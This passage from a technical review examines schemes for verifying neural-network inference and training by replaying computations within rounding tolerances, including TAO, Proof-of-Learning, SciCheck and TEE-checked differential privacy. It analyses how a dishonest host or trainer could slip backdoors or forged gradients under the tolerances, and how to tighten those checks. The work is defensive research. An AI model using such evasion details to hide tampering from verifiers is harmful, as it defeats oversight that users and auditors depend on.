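For the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while its bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For ResNet-152, an image classifier, both were around 10⁻⁵. The worst-case bounds apply to any hardware that follows the standard, but a check based on measured thresholds may wrongly reject an honest host with a new GPU or new software until someone repeats the measurements.

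### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes that fix the weights, the sequence of operations and the measured thresholds. The host publishes a hash of each input and output. If a challenger repeats the calculation and gets a result outside the threshold, the two of them look for the operation responsible:

1. The host divides the operations into consecutive groups and publishes hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each group.
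2. The challenger recomputes the groups and picks the first one with an output outside the threshold. This means accepting the earlier groups, and therefore the numbers that enter the chosen one.
3. They divide the chosen group in the same way and continue until only one operation remains.

With 2,000 operations and two groups per round, the search takes 11 rounds, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The whole search requires the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

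The two sides now agree on the inputs to the last operation, so an honest host's result can differ only through rounding there. If the host's result breaks the worst-case bound, a short proof settles the dispute. Otherwise, the members of a small committee repeat the operation and vote on whether the result is within the tighter, measured thresholds. This vote works only if most of the committee is honest.

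Nobody repeats most calculations to check them, so TAO relies on fines. If people check 5% of answers and a host saves $1 on each answer by cheating, the fine has to exceed about $20. A fine that large should deter a host who cheats to save money, but it is less effective against an attacker who needs only one false answer, because that answer has a 95% chance of going unchecked.

### An attacker who knows every threshold

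In the attack test, the host knows the weights, the input and all the tolerances, and can alter the output of any operation. Yao and colleagues used optimization to search for deviations that produced a chosen wrong answer while staying within the tolerance at every operation. They tested the attack on BERT-large classifying texts, ResNet-152 classifying photographs, and Qwen3-8B predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

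For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by how far their scores fell below the top score, divided them into five groups, and picked a random target from each group. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the target, for the group where the attack did best.

| Model | Measured thresholds | Measured thresholds, relaxed threefold | Probabilistic worst-case bound | Strict worst-case bound |
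|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

The 2.4% for Qwen3-8B corresponds to 12 of 500 attempts. The paper highlights this figure for worst-case bounds, but it applies to the probabilistic version. The strict version, the only one that never rejects correct rounding, let through more than half of the attacks on BERT-large in the easiest group. The measured thresholds caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs.

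The threefold relaxation is probably the same as the safety margin of three in TAO's normal thresholds, since the paper uses the same symbol for both. If so, the test covers the thresholds that TAO would actually use, and does not show that wider ones would be safe.

### One tolerance per operation or one for the answer

A single tolerance on the final answer has to allow for all the differences that arise during an honest computation, and it doesn't limit how the host computes the answer. The host could run a different model if its answer were close enough. Under TAO, the host has to match thousands of intermediate results and can't make a large change to any of them.

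*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared a host's output tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model that used the same random seed. This comparison easily detected a host that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. But when it had to accept honest results from both A100 and H200 GPUs, the wider tolerance made it hard to detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's word choices.

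*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) set a tolerance on how far an answer could differ in meaning, instead of on rounding error. The check accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions. It also accepted fabricated answers to the right question in 27 of 29 trials. Repeating the calculation more times didn't help, because it only measured the difference more precisely and the threshold was still too wide.

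Separate tolerances for each operation have their own weakness because they give the attacker thousands of places to make a small change. Their security depends on whether those changes can add up. Yao and colleagues found that differences between honest runs on different GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operations to the last, apart from isolated spikes. They measured the thresholds in complete runs, so if the differences had grown along the way, later operations would have had wider tolerances.

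But this doesn't show that an attacker's changes would also fail to accumulate, because an optimizer selects changes that reinforce one another. The attack results are better evidence. On BERT-large, all the deviations together closed less than 1% of the gap between the top answer and the target, even with the thresholds relaxed threefold. On the other two models, they closed at most 12%.

These percentages are small partly because the target tokens were far behind. Qwen3-8B chooses among about 150,000 tokens, so even the easiest group contained about 30,000, and a random one of these would rarely fit the text. The published figures imply an average gap in that group of about 18 points on the scale of the model's scores. The attack closed 0.77 points of that gap under the measured thresholds and 2.05 under the relaxed ones.

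When two tokens' scores are 2.05 points apart, the higher one is about eight times as likely. If an attacker could raise the second-placed token's score by that much, they could make it the model's top choice wherever it was at least an eighth as likely as the first. I think the 0% result therefore shows that an attacker can't make the model produce an arbitrary word, but it doesn't rule out switching the output to a word the model already considered likely.

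Yao and colleagues recognize that differences within the tolerance can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and suggest choosing a tie-break rule in advance. That would work for gaps the size of ordinary rounding error, but a rule that treated tokens two points apart as tied would noticeably change what the model writes.

A challenger would probably notice a shift of 0.77 points in the final scores, since honest differences are usually thousands of times smaller. But the search might then find no single operation outside its tolerance. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* that deviations no larger than honest differences between GPUs could still disrupt language models, and that most of the checks they tested did not identify the machine responsible. A verifier should therefore limit the total difference as well as the difference in each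 operation, and be willing to reject a result without knowing where it went wrong.

### Less room in 32-bit arithmetic

All of TAO's tests used 32-bit arithmetic and software settings that reduce random variation. Companies often run language models in 16-bit formats, which have much larger rounding errors. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic on language and image models with up to 14 billion weights. They looked for the smallest deviations in a model's intermediate results that would change its answer.

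In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the harmful deviations were often within or close to the range of honest error, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest harmful deviation in every configuration.

Jin and colleagues add that a host rarely has time to optimize an attack while a user waits for an answer. But a trainer can spend weeks on a single change that will affect every later user.

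A verifier may also be able to avoid the tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya reproduced outputs bit for bit with ordinary inference software by matching the GPU type, the software versions, the number format and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one extra number per pass through the model. The outputs matched except on some compressed models whose software used atomic additions.

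### Altered calculations and altered weights

TAO fixes the weights before the host runs anything, so it tests attacks that tamper with the calculation, not the weights. If a trainer has already planted a backdoor, the attacker's answer is the correct result of running the model, so an honest host will compute it and every challenger will agree.

The protocol could still expose some changes made after release. In Li, Meng and colleagues' example of a one-bit backdoor, flipping the bit raised the target class's score by 0.075 even on an ordinary image. That is about 7,500 times 10⁻⁵, the upper end of the typical error range in TAO's measurements. The networks differ, but a challenger who repeated the calculation with the original weights would probably notice the change without knowing the trigger.

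Jin and colleagues altered all of a model's weights at once and looked for the smallest change that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a chosen wrong answer. To make the attack as easy as possible, they optimized each change for a single example. The changes still had to be orders of magnitude larger than the replay error over a few training steps, even in bfloat16.

This is encouraging for a verifier who replays short stretches of training, although a better attack might need smaller changes. Jin and colleagues also compared the changes only with replay error, not with run-to-run noise.

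A single inference is also far shorter than a training run, and the host's deviations affect only one answer because the next request starts again from the committed weights. In training, accepted deviations can build up from step to step, which is why *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets a limit for the whole run. Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by finding the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operation within it, but their attack tests cover only inference.

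## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A verifier who repeats a training run in short stretches, each from a saved checkpoint, avoids most of the rounding error that builds up over a full repeat. For the ResNet-20 in *Proof-of-Learning*, the error of a full repeat was nearly a thousand times that of a single step. Using deterministic software instead reduced the error of a full repeat by only about 40%, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On a ResNet-50, it made no difference to the error.

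### The training record and the replay

Under *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer keeps a record of the run that contains:

- the weights, saved every k steps
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of each batch's data
- the learning rate and other settings for each step.

The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier checks it in four steps:

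1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, they have to pass a statistical test for the declared distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and pick the largest few moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each of these, load the earlier checkpoint, confirm that the data match the hashes, and repeat the k steps.
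4. Accept the stretch if the recomputed weights are within a distance δ of the recorded ones.

The ResNet-20 run had 200 passes of 390 steps. If the trainer saved the weights every 39 steps, each pass would have ten stretches, and a verifier who checked two stretches per pass would repeat a fifth of the training. The trainer would have to store 2,000 checkpoints, which would take about 2 gigabytes for this network but 32 terabytes for a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. Saving less often takes less storage but makes each stretch longer, which increases the replay error and requires a larger δ.

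Jia and colleagues designed the scheme mainly to settle who owns a model, so they wanted to prevent a thief from producing a convincing record with less computation than training requires. But a trainer who wants to hide a backdoor doesn't need to save computation. They can carry out the full training run honestly and tamper with only a small part of it.

### How false records passed

Fang and colleagues found two ways to pass the check with a false record, without doing most of the training it describes. The first exploits the fixed tolerance, δ. If the recorded step and the recomputed step are both much shorter than δ, they can't be more than δ apart, whatever their directions. A record made up of tiny steps can therefore pass even if the verifier checks every stretch. The second works when the verifier checks only the largest moves, because a forger can influence which moves those are.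 Both kinds of false record passed in tests on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50.

They handle tiny steps by scaling the tolerance to the length of the step. If two steps differ by less than half the length of the shorter one, the angle between them is less than 30 degrees, so a step in an unrelated direction fails the check however short it is.

Fang and colleagues also looked for a genuine training path from new starting weights to someone else's finished model. They tried every training image in turn, and none produced an update that moved the weights closer to the target. This result is reassuring about stolen models but less so about backdoors, because a backdoored model can lie much closer to the clean model than an independently trained model does.

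### Fixed seeds and memorization tests

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the harder goal of showing which data produced a model even if the trainer is willing to spend as much computation as honest training needs. They derive the seed for the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example changes the seed, so a trainer can't design examples to steer particular steps. The trainer also adds a 32-bit number of their choice. This allows about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so the method doesn't rule out backdoors planted through the choice of random numbers.

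The paper also describes a way to test every stretch without repeating it. A language model is usually slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For each example, the verifier subtracts the model's loss on that example from its average loss on text held out of training. If the average is 3.2 and the example's loss is 3.0, the memorization score is 0.2. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the average score for each stretch's data was highest at the next checkpoint. Checkpoints made by blending two others didn't show this pattern. Testing 1% of the data was enough to reveal this, and the new tests together took about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The verifier then replays any stretch that looks suspicious and divides the error by how far the weights moved.

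The memorization scores can show that the declared data went into the model, but they can't rule out other data. The verifier can look for undeclared data by measuring how far the weights moved. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one stretch of training, or 5% from a different source, the weights moved noticeably further than usual. They acknowledge that their tests would miss smaller additions of data, including ones that plant a backdoor, and small direct changes to the weights.

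### Replay errors and forged batches

A dishonest trainer can also record the true weights but lie about the data, which is called data forging. The trainer replaces a batch in the record with different examples that would have produced almost the same update, and blames the remaining difference on rounding. Suliman and colleagues studied data forging mainly as a way to hide the use of private or copyrighted data, but a trainer could try to hide poisoned images in the same way.

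They measured the replay errors mentioned earlier to test whether rounding could explain the difference. The table gives the largest L2 error for each network.

| Network and task | Weights | 32-bit | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, census data | 1,601 | below 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | about 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
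| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | up to 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Small VGG, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | below 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The number format affected the errors most. Raising the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed them by at most a factor of ten, and larger networks did not consistently have larger errors.

The choice of GPU also mattered. For LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic, deterministic mode eliminated the error when both runs used the same type of GPU, but raised it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ when the types differed. A verifier who calibrates δ on one type of GPU could therefore reject an honest trainer who used another, even if the error is a hundred times smaller than any plausible attack.

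Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging attacks. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest replay error in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier with a well-calibrated tolerance would easily notice errors this large.

Replacing a single example was easier because the rest of the batch stayed the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error was about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the replay error. In bfloat16, with one example replaced in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the replay error. The attack worked best on examples the model already handled well, since these contribute little to the update.

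This makes it hard to hide a poisoned example throughout training. The example normally appears once in each pass through the data, and the forger has to replace it every time, including early on, when the model's loss on it is high. A backdoor that needs hundreds of poisoned examples would be even harder to hide. However, the tests covered only existing attacks, and many companies now train in bfloat16, where the margin was narrowest.

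### SciCheck's error measure and tolerance

SciCheck, the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids both weaknesses that let false records pass. It scales the error to the length of the stretch and picks the stretches at random.

The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the trainer saves the starting weights, the state of the optimizer (the program that turns gradients into weight changes), the list of batches and the final weights. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single hash that commits them to all the checkpoints from that pass. The verifier later uses random numbers generated after the hashes were published to pick ten segments, then repeats those segments.

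Let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the trainer's weights at the end, and ŵ the verifier's recomputed weights at the end. The error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

If the recomputed segment moved the weights by 2 and ended 0.02 from the trainer's result, the error is 0.02/2 = 0.01. If the trainer skipped the segment and submitted the same weights for its start and end, the error is exactly 1.

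The verifier trains a reference model and sets the tolerance at the largest error in that run multiplied by a safety factor of ten. For a small convolutional network (CNN) that told cats from dogs, this gave tolerances of 0.05 to 0.84, so the largest honest errors were between 0.5% and 8.4% of the distance a segment moved. The replay check still rejected a few honest CNN runs, but it rejected none in two further experiments that used a new reference model at one network size. This suggests that calibrating on several reference runs would allow a smaller safety factor without more false alarms.

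### Results on fabricated runs

Nguyen and colleagues tested 1,620 runs of the CNN and two other small networks, none with more than about 500,000 weights. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted at least 10% of the training examples. Both kinds of tampering affect the whole run, so every segment the verifier draws will fail.

In the fabricated runs, the trainer stopped early and invented the rest. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws k at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten draws, this gives:

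| Share of the run that was fabricated | Predicted maximum share that pass | Measured share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the CNN, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier happened to draw only genuine segments. In the other, mentioned earlier, a partly computed segment passed because the tolerance was loose.

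SciCheck also compares gradient statistics with those from the verifier's reference run. This comparison didn't help against fabrication, and only replay showed that the computation had not taken place. The trainer copied genuine statistics from earlier in the run and added a little noise, so the best of three statistical detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

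### The chance of drawing one tampered segment

A backdoor might need only one tampered segment, which random checks are much less likely to find. The CNN runs had 83 segments. If the trainer tampers with one and the verifier draws ten, the chance of drawing it is

10 / 83 ≈ 12%.

The trainer therefore escapes detection about 88% of the time, even if the tampering would be obvious to anyone who replayed that segment. The longest runs had 664 segments, so the chance of catching it in those runs is 10 / 664, or about 1.5%. Nguyen and colleagues report this range of 1.5% to 12% and give a backdoor as the example.

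The verifier needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated. Catching a single tampered segment among 83 with the same probability takes 79 draws, which means repeating almost the whole run.

Replaying every segment is practical for small models. Replaying ten CNN segments took 0.88 seconds, so replaying all 83 would take about 7.3 seconds, roughly as long as one training run. The verifier has already spent that much time on the reference model. The savings from random checks matter for large models, where a second training run takes a lot of compute and keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of storage.

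A verifier can improve its odds of catching tampering by always replaying the final segments and drawing the others at random. Further training can weaken or remove a backdoor, as several fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed, so a trainer has a reason to tamper late. The verifier also has to keep the draws secret until the trainer has committed the whole run. If the verifier reveals them after each pass through the data, a trainer who has seen all ten draws knows that nobody will check the rest.

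### Linking the last checkpoint to the released file

Even replaying every segment can't reveal a backdoor added after the final checkpoint. A trainer could complete an honest run, submit accurate checkpoints, and then add a backdoor to the model file before releasing it. Every replay would succeed, however small the tolerance, but the released model would no longer match the final checkpoint.

SciCheck as published has this gap. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could submit segments from one run and the model from another. The algorithms printed in *Proof-of-Learning* have a similar problem if followed literally. The trainer saves the weights before each step, so the record never includes the weights after the last step. The verifier checks each pass only when the next one begins, so it never checks the final pass. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's text treats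 the final weights as part of the record, but anyone who copies the algorithms would need to correct it.

The solution is for the verifier to compare the hash of the released file with the hash of the last checkpoint. This comparison needs no tolerance because both files come from the trainer and neither involves a new calculation, so rounding can't explain even a one-bit difference. If the trainer compresses the weights before release, they must declare the method so that the verifier can apply it to the last checkpoint before comparing.

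Each segment also has to start from the same checkpoint that ended the previous one. If the two were stored as separate files, a trainer could change the model between segments. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by storing each boundary checkpoint only once and using it for both segments. The first checkpoint has to match the declared starting model, and the last has to match the model the client receives. If the trainer was supposed to adjust only some of the weights, the verifier also confirms that the others haven't changed. The trainer commits to all of this before anyone draws the segments to check.

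In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) link all the training steps in a signed chain. Software running alongside the training computes short fingerprints of the weights before and after each step, adds them to the chain, and repeats randomly chosen steps. For a language model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They prove a limit on how likely the verifier is to accept a final model that isn't on the record. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the software that signs the chain, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines.

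To save time, the fingerprint records the weights only along a limited set of directions. Liu and Sharma prove that no sparse change can leave the fingerprint unaltered, and they rely on the repeated steps to catch diffuse changes. An ordinary hash is safer for the final link to the released file because it covers every bit and takes little time to compute once.

### Changes smaller than the tolerance

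Once the verifier has linked all the checkpoints and replayed every segment, a trainer can hide a change only within the tolerance. Suppose a segment moves the weights by 4. With a SciCheck tolerance of 0.65, the verifier accepts anything within 2.6 of the recomputed result, which is more than the 2.3 that Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 backdoor needed at ε = 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 0.2, so the verifier would reject the same change. These distances are only illustrative, because SciCheck's CNN is a different network and nobody has published how far its segments moved. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a trainer who designs a change to fit the tolerance.

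Scaling the tolerance to how far the weights move in a segment helps towards the end of training, when developers usually make the steps smaller. If the last segment moves the weights by only 0.4, even a tolerance of 0.65 times that movement permits a change of 0.26. A trainer might then divide a larger change among several segments, and only a limit on the total error would prevent this.

Su and colleagues tested a different comparison, OVIG. After replaying a segment, the verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at both the recomputed weights and the trainer's weights, then compares the two gradients number by number. As in TAO, the limits on how much they may differ come from honest runs on different GPUs. An attacker who knew these limits tried to change selected predictions without exceeding them. The attacker never succeeded against OVIG, even with segments of 2,000 steps, but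 did succeed against *Proof-of-Learning* in at least one setting when the verifier replayed single steps.

These results suggest that comparing gradients can reveal tampering that a single weight distance misses, but the comparison may be weak against some backdoors. A small weight change δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. This change is small along directions where the loss on ordinary data is nearly flat, which Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests are better suited to backdoors. A verifier who has already replayed the segment can compare both the weights and the gradients with little extra computation.

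### Recording how numbers were rounded

The rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues, mentioned earlier, remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. This rounding nearly always removes the differences between GPUs, but when a result lies very close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer records the direction in such cases, and the auditor follows it. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of these corrections per training step, but the trainer can't predict which ones, so the full log for a ResNet-50 took up about 96 megabytes per step, or roughly 7.5 terabytes over the run's 100 passes. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Honest checkpoints match exactly, so the two sides can compare hashes and use a binary search to find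 the first step where they disagree. A dishonest trainer could still falsify some rounding directions, and the auditor would follow them when a result is close enough to the midpoint. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version still has to follow the declared data and settings. That is plausible given how few corrections the auditor makes, but they haven't proved it, and they leave a full analysis of falsified logs to future work.

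## Limiting the total deviation that a tolerance lets through

A trainer who stays within the tolerance at every step can still make a large change by spreading it over many steps. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) treat the tolerance as something an attacker can exploit. They show how a verifier can limit the total error it accepts over a whole run while checking only a tenth of the steps.

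### An untrusted GPU and a trusted processor

The aim is to verify that a company trained its model with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. To provide this guarantee, the company shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, called the clipping norm, then averages the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives the company a motive to cheat. In one test on CIFAR-10, an image classifier's accuracy was 92.38% without differential privacy and 53.48% under a strict privacy setting.

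A regulator could trust the result if all the training ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner and can prove which program it ran. But this took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as GPU training for language models, and about 20 times as long for CIFAR-10. Ge and colleagues therefore split each step between the two:

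1. The GPU, which the company controls, computes the average clipped gradient and sends it to the trusted processor.
2. The processor decides at random whether to check the step. If it does, it recomputes the gradient from the same weights and examples and compares the two.
3. The processor adds the noise, updates its own copy of the weights, and sends the GPU the seed for the noise so that the GPU can make the same update.

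The company sees the noise only after it has submitted the gradient, so it can't design a false gradient to suit the noise. At the end, the processor releases its own copy of the weights with a signed certificate. This leaves no gap between the last checkpoint and the released file, unlike in some schemes that replay segments.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), an earlier system, used a similar split to stop backdoors. It clipped gradients so tightly that one unchecked step could do little harm, so an attacker had to cheat on many steps and risk a check each time. But it set no limit on the total rounding error that the checks would accept.

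### Why a single tolerance fails

Ge and colleagues measure the error at each step as the L2 distance between the two gradients, divided by the clipping norm. An error of 1 therefore means that this distance equals the clipping norm, which is also the maximum possible length of an honest average gradient.

Most errors in honest runs are tiny, but a few are about ten times larger. These usually occur when an example's gradient is almost exactly as long as the clipping norm, because clipping can then amplify a rounding difference. A verifier that sets the tolerance just above the common errors will reject honest runs, but if it raises the tolerance to allow the rare ones, a cheating company can deviate by that much at every step.

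For RoBERTa, an older language model used to classify text, the checks have to accept errors of up to about 0.0119 units. One RoBERTa run had 14,210 steps, so with a single tolerance of 0.0119, the company could deviate by a total of about 168 units without failing a check.

### A running total and a count

The processor first applies a cheap test to every gradient, checked or not, and stops training if the gradient is longer than the clipping norm. When it also recomputes the gradient, the result depends on the size of the error. For RoBERTa, the rules are:

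- **Up to 0.0016 units:** The processor accepts the step and adds the error to a running total. It stops training if the total exceeds 0.088.
- **More than 0.0016 units:** The processor recomputes the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic and compares again. If the new error is at most 0.0119, it accepts the step and adds one to a count. It stops training if the count exceeds 25.
- **More than 0.0119 units after the 64-bit comparison:** The processor stops training immediately.

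The 64-bit calculation nearly eliminates the processor's own rounding error, but it can't rule out that the remaining difference is deliberate. A company could cause a large error on purpose and keep it just below 0.0119, so the processor counts these cases. CIFAR-10 had no rare large errors, so its checks skip the 64-bit calculation and accept up to five errors of at most twice the usual threshold.

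### How hidden checks limit the unchecked steps

The running total includes only the steps that the processor checks, but it also limits how the company can deviate in the others. The processor randomly decides whether to check each step after the gradient arrives, so the company can't save its deviations for unchecked steps.

Suppose the company shifts every RoBERTa gradient by 0.0016 units. The running total can include 55 such errors without exceeding its limit. Since the processor checks one step in ten on average, it will usually stop training after about 560 steps, when the total deviation is about 0.9 units. The deviation would reach 1.37 units only after about 856 steps, and training would last that long only if the processor checked no more than 55 of them instead of the expected 86.

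Ge and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of luck. Let p be the share of steps checked, τ the largest error that goes into the running total, and K the limit on that total. The probability that these small deviations add up to at least G without exceeding K is at most

exp(−(pG − K)² / (2p(1 − p)τ(G + τ) + ⅔τ(pG − K))).

Here pG is the amount the checks should find on average, so the probability falls quickly as pG rises above K. With p = 0.1, τ = 0.0016, K = 0.088 and G = 1.37, the probability is about 0.005. The bound holds even if the company changes the size, direction and timing of its deviations in response to everything that has happened so far. It doesn't cover a company that can predict the random choice, for example through a flaw in the processor.

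A similar argument covers the larger errors. If the count can't exceed 25 and the processor checks one step in ten, the company has at most a 4.5% chance of getting more than about 350 steps with these errors through. At 0.0119 units each, 350 steps add about 4.1 units to the total.

The budget for the whole run is the sum of the two allowances. In each case, the company has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the budget through accepted errors and still getting a certificate. The last row of the table shows the total if the company could use the largest accepted error at every step.

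| Measured in units, except the count | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error added to the running total | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0007 |
| Limit on the running total | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Largest error accepted | 0.0119 | 0.0049 | 0.0015 |
| Limit on the count of larger errors | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Budget for the whole run | 5.48 | 9.50 | 2.51 |
| Total with a single tolerance | 168 to 182 | 28 to 32 | 7.3 |

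The running total and the count reduce the possible deviation by a factor of at least 30 for RoBERTa, but by a factor of only about 3 for GPT-2 and CIFAR-10.

### Honest errors use up the limit too

The verifier can't choose a much smaller limit, because honest errors also count toward the running total. In the worst GPT-2 run, honest errors were expected to use about 73% of the limit. Ge and colleagues calculate that if GPT-2's honest errors were 30% larger, the chance of stopping an honest run could exceed their target of one in a thousand. They tested the final settings on only one new run, with RoBERTa, where that chance was negligible. A different type of GPU would need new measurements.

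Longer runs need higher limits because errors from honest training keep adding up. If the errors stay the same size, a run with ten times as many steps needs roughly ten times the limit, which also increases the total deviation an attacker can introduce. An attacker who needs a fixed total deviation would therefore hide it more easily in a longer run.

The running total adds the lengths of the errors and ignores their directions. Adding the errors as vectors might expose a consistent bias, like the one in shared training, and so allow a lower limit. Ge and colleagues didn't try this.

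### What the budget does to detection

A company can also submit a completely false gradient and hope that the processor doesn't check that step. If the processor checks 10% of steps, one forgery goes undetected 90% of the time, but 40 forgeries all go undetected only 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.48%, of the time.

Ge and colleagues then ask how much the tolerance helps such an attacker. In their tests, a small deviation of r units moved the model about r times as far toward the attacker's goal as a complete forgery did. If the company can get 10 units of deviation through the tolerance, slightly more than any of the three budgets, it needs only 30 complete forgeries. The chance of detection then falls to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.76%.

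The loss is small because the attack is large. The same formula gives very different results for smaller attacks:

| Total deviation needed | Detection with no tolerance | Detection if 10 units pass through the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 98.52% | 95.76% |
| 20 units | 87.8% | 65.1% |
| 12 units | 71.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 units | 65.1% | 0% |

The last column is too pessimistic for small attacks, because a company that tries to use the whole budget will probably exceed one of the limits. For RoBERTa, this would happen at roughly 4 units on average, instead of 5.48. The guarantee still offers little protection against an attack that needs much less than the budget.

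### The cost of checking

At a 10% checking rate, the system added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time of the language models. The overhead is low because the processor checks steps in the background while training continues, and issues the certificate only after every check has passed. These runs also trained only small matrices added to the models. Training all the weights would mean sending much larger gradients to the processor.

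The CIFAR-10 checks were much slower, so Ge and colleagues timed them only at lower rates. Checking 2% of steps added 13.0% to training time, and checking 5% added 30.6%. With the same limits, the CIFAR-10 budget would be 12.66 units at 2% and 5.05 at 5%, compared with 2.51 at 10%.

### Could a backdoor need less than a gain in accuracy?

Ge and colleagues tested only attacks that tried to raise accuracy. The attacker trained a second model without privacy, then forged gradients that pulled the certified model toward the second one. Under the strict privacy setting, 50 forged steps improved results by less than one point on all tasks but one, which gained about 2.3 points. Under a much weaker privacy setting, 120 forged steps out of 5,000 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 72.23% to as much as 85.38%.

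They did not try to plant a backdoor, and they say their accounting doesn't determine what a given deviation can do to a model. A backdoor might need less deviation than a general gain in accuracy. To raise accuracy, an attacker has to improve the model's answers to many ordinary inputs while the privacy noise keeps disturbing them. A backdoor changes only the answers to triggered inputs. Ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so later training steps may do little to undo the change. Nobody has tested this argument against a deviation budget.

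Ge and colleagues' privacy analysis shows how much the attacker's goal matters. If the attacker uses the forged steps to expose one person's record, the privacy guarantee can weaken by a factor of about 2N√(M/T), where N is the number of training examples, M the number of forged steps and T the total number of steps. They say this factor can reach hundreds. For 50 forged steps in a RoBERTa run with 363,846 examples and 14,210 steps, it is about 43,000. They consider this worst case unlikely because it wouldn't help a company that wants accuracy, but a backdoor attacker wouldn't be seeking accuracy.

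Experiments also suggest that a backdoor can be planted with very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

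In a RoBERTa run with batches of 256, clipping limits each example's contribution to the average gradient to 1/256 of a unit. Together, 250 examples would therefore contribute at most about one unit, well below the budget of 5.48. This comparison indicates only the rough scale, because Souly and colleagues used different models and trained them without privacy noise.

The noise wouldn't necessarily hide a deviation of this size. On the same RoBERTa task, the noise in any single direction partly cancels and typically adds up to about 0.30 units over the run, but an attacker can avoid this cancellation by making every deviation point the same way.

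The budget can also correspond to a substantial change in the weights. The CIFAR-10 runs used a clipping norm of 1 and a learning rate of 2.0, which multiplies each gradient before it changes the weights. With plain gradient descent at that rate, deviations totalling 2.51 units could directly move the weights by up to 5.0. Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 backdoor needed a weight change of about 2.3 at ε = 0.005. However, the networks differ, and later training could reverse part of the change.

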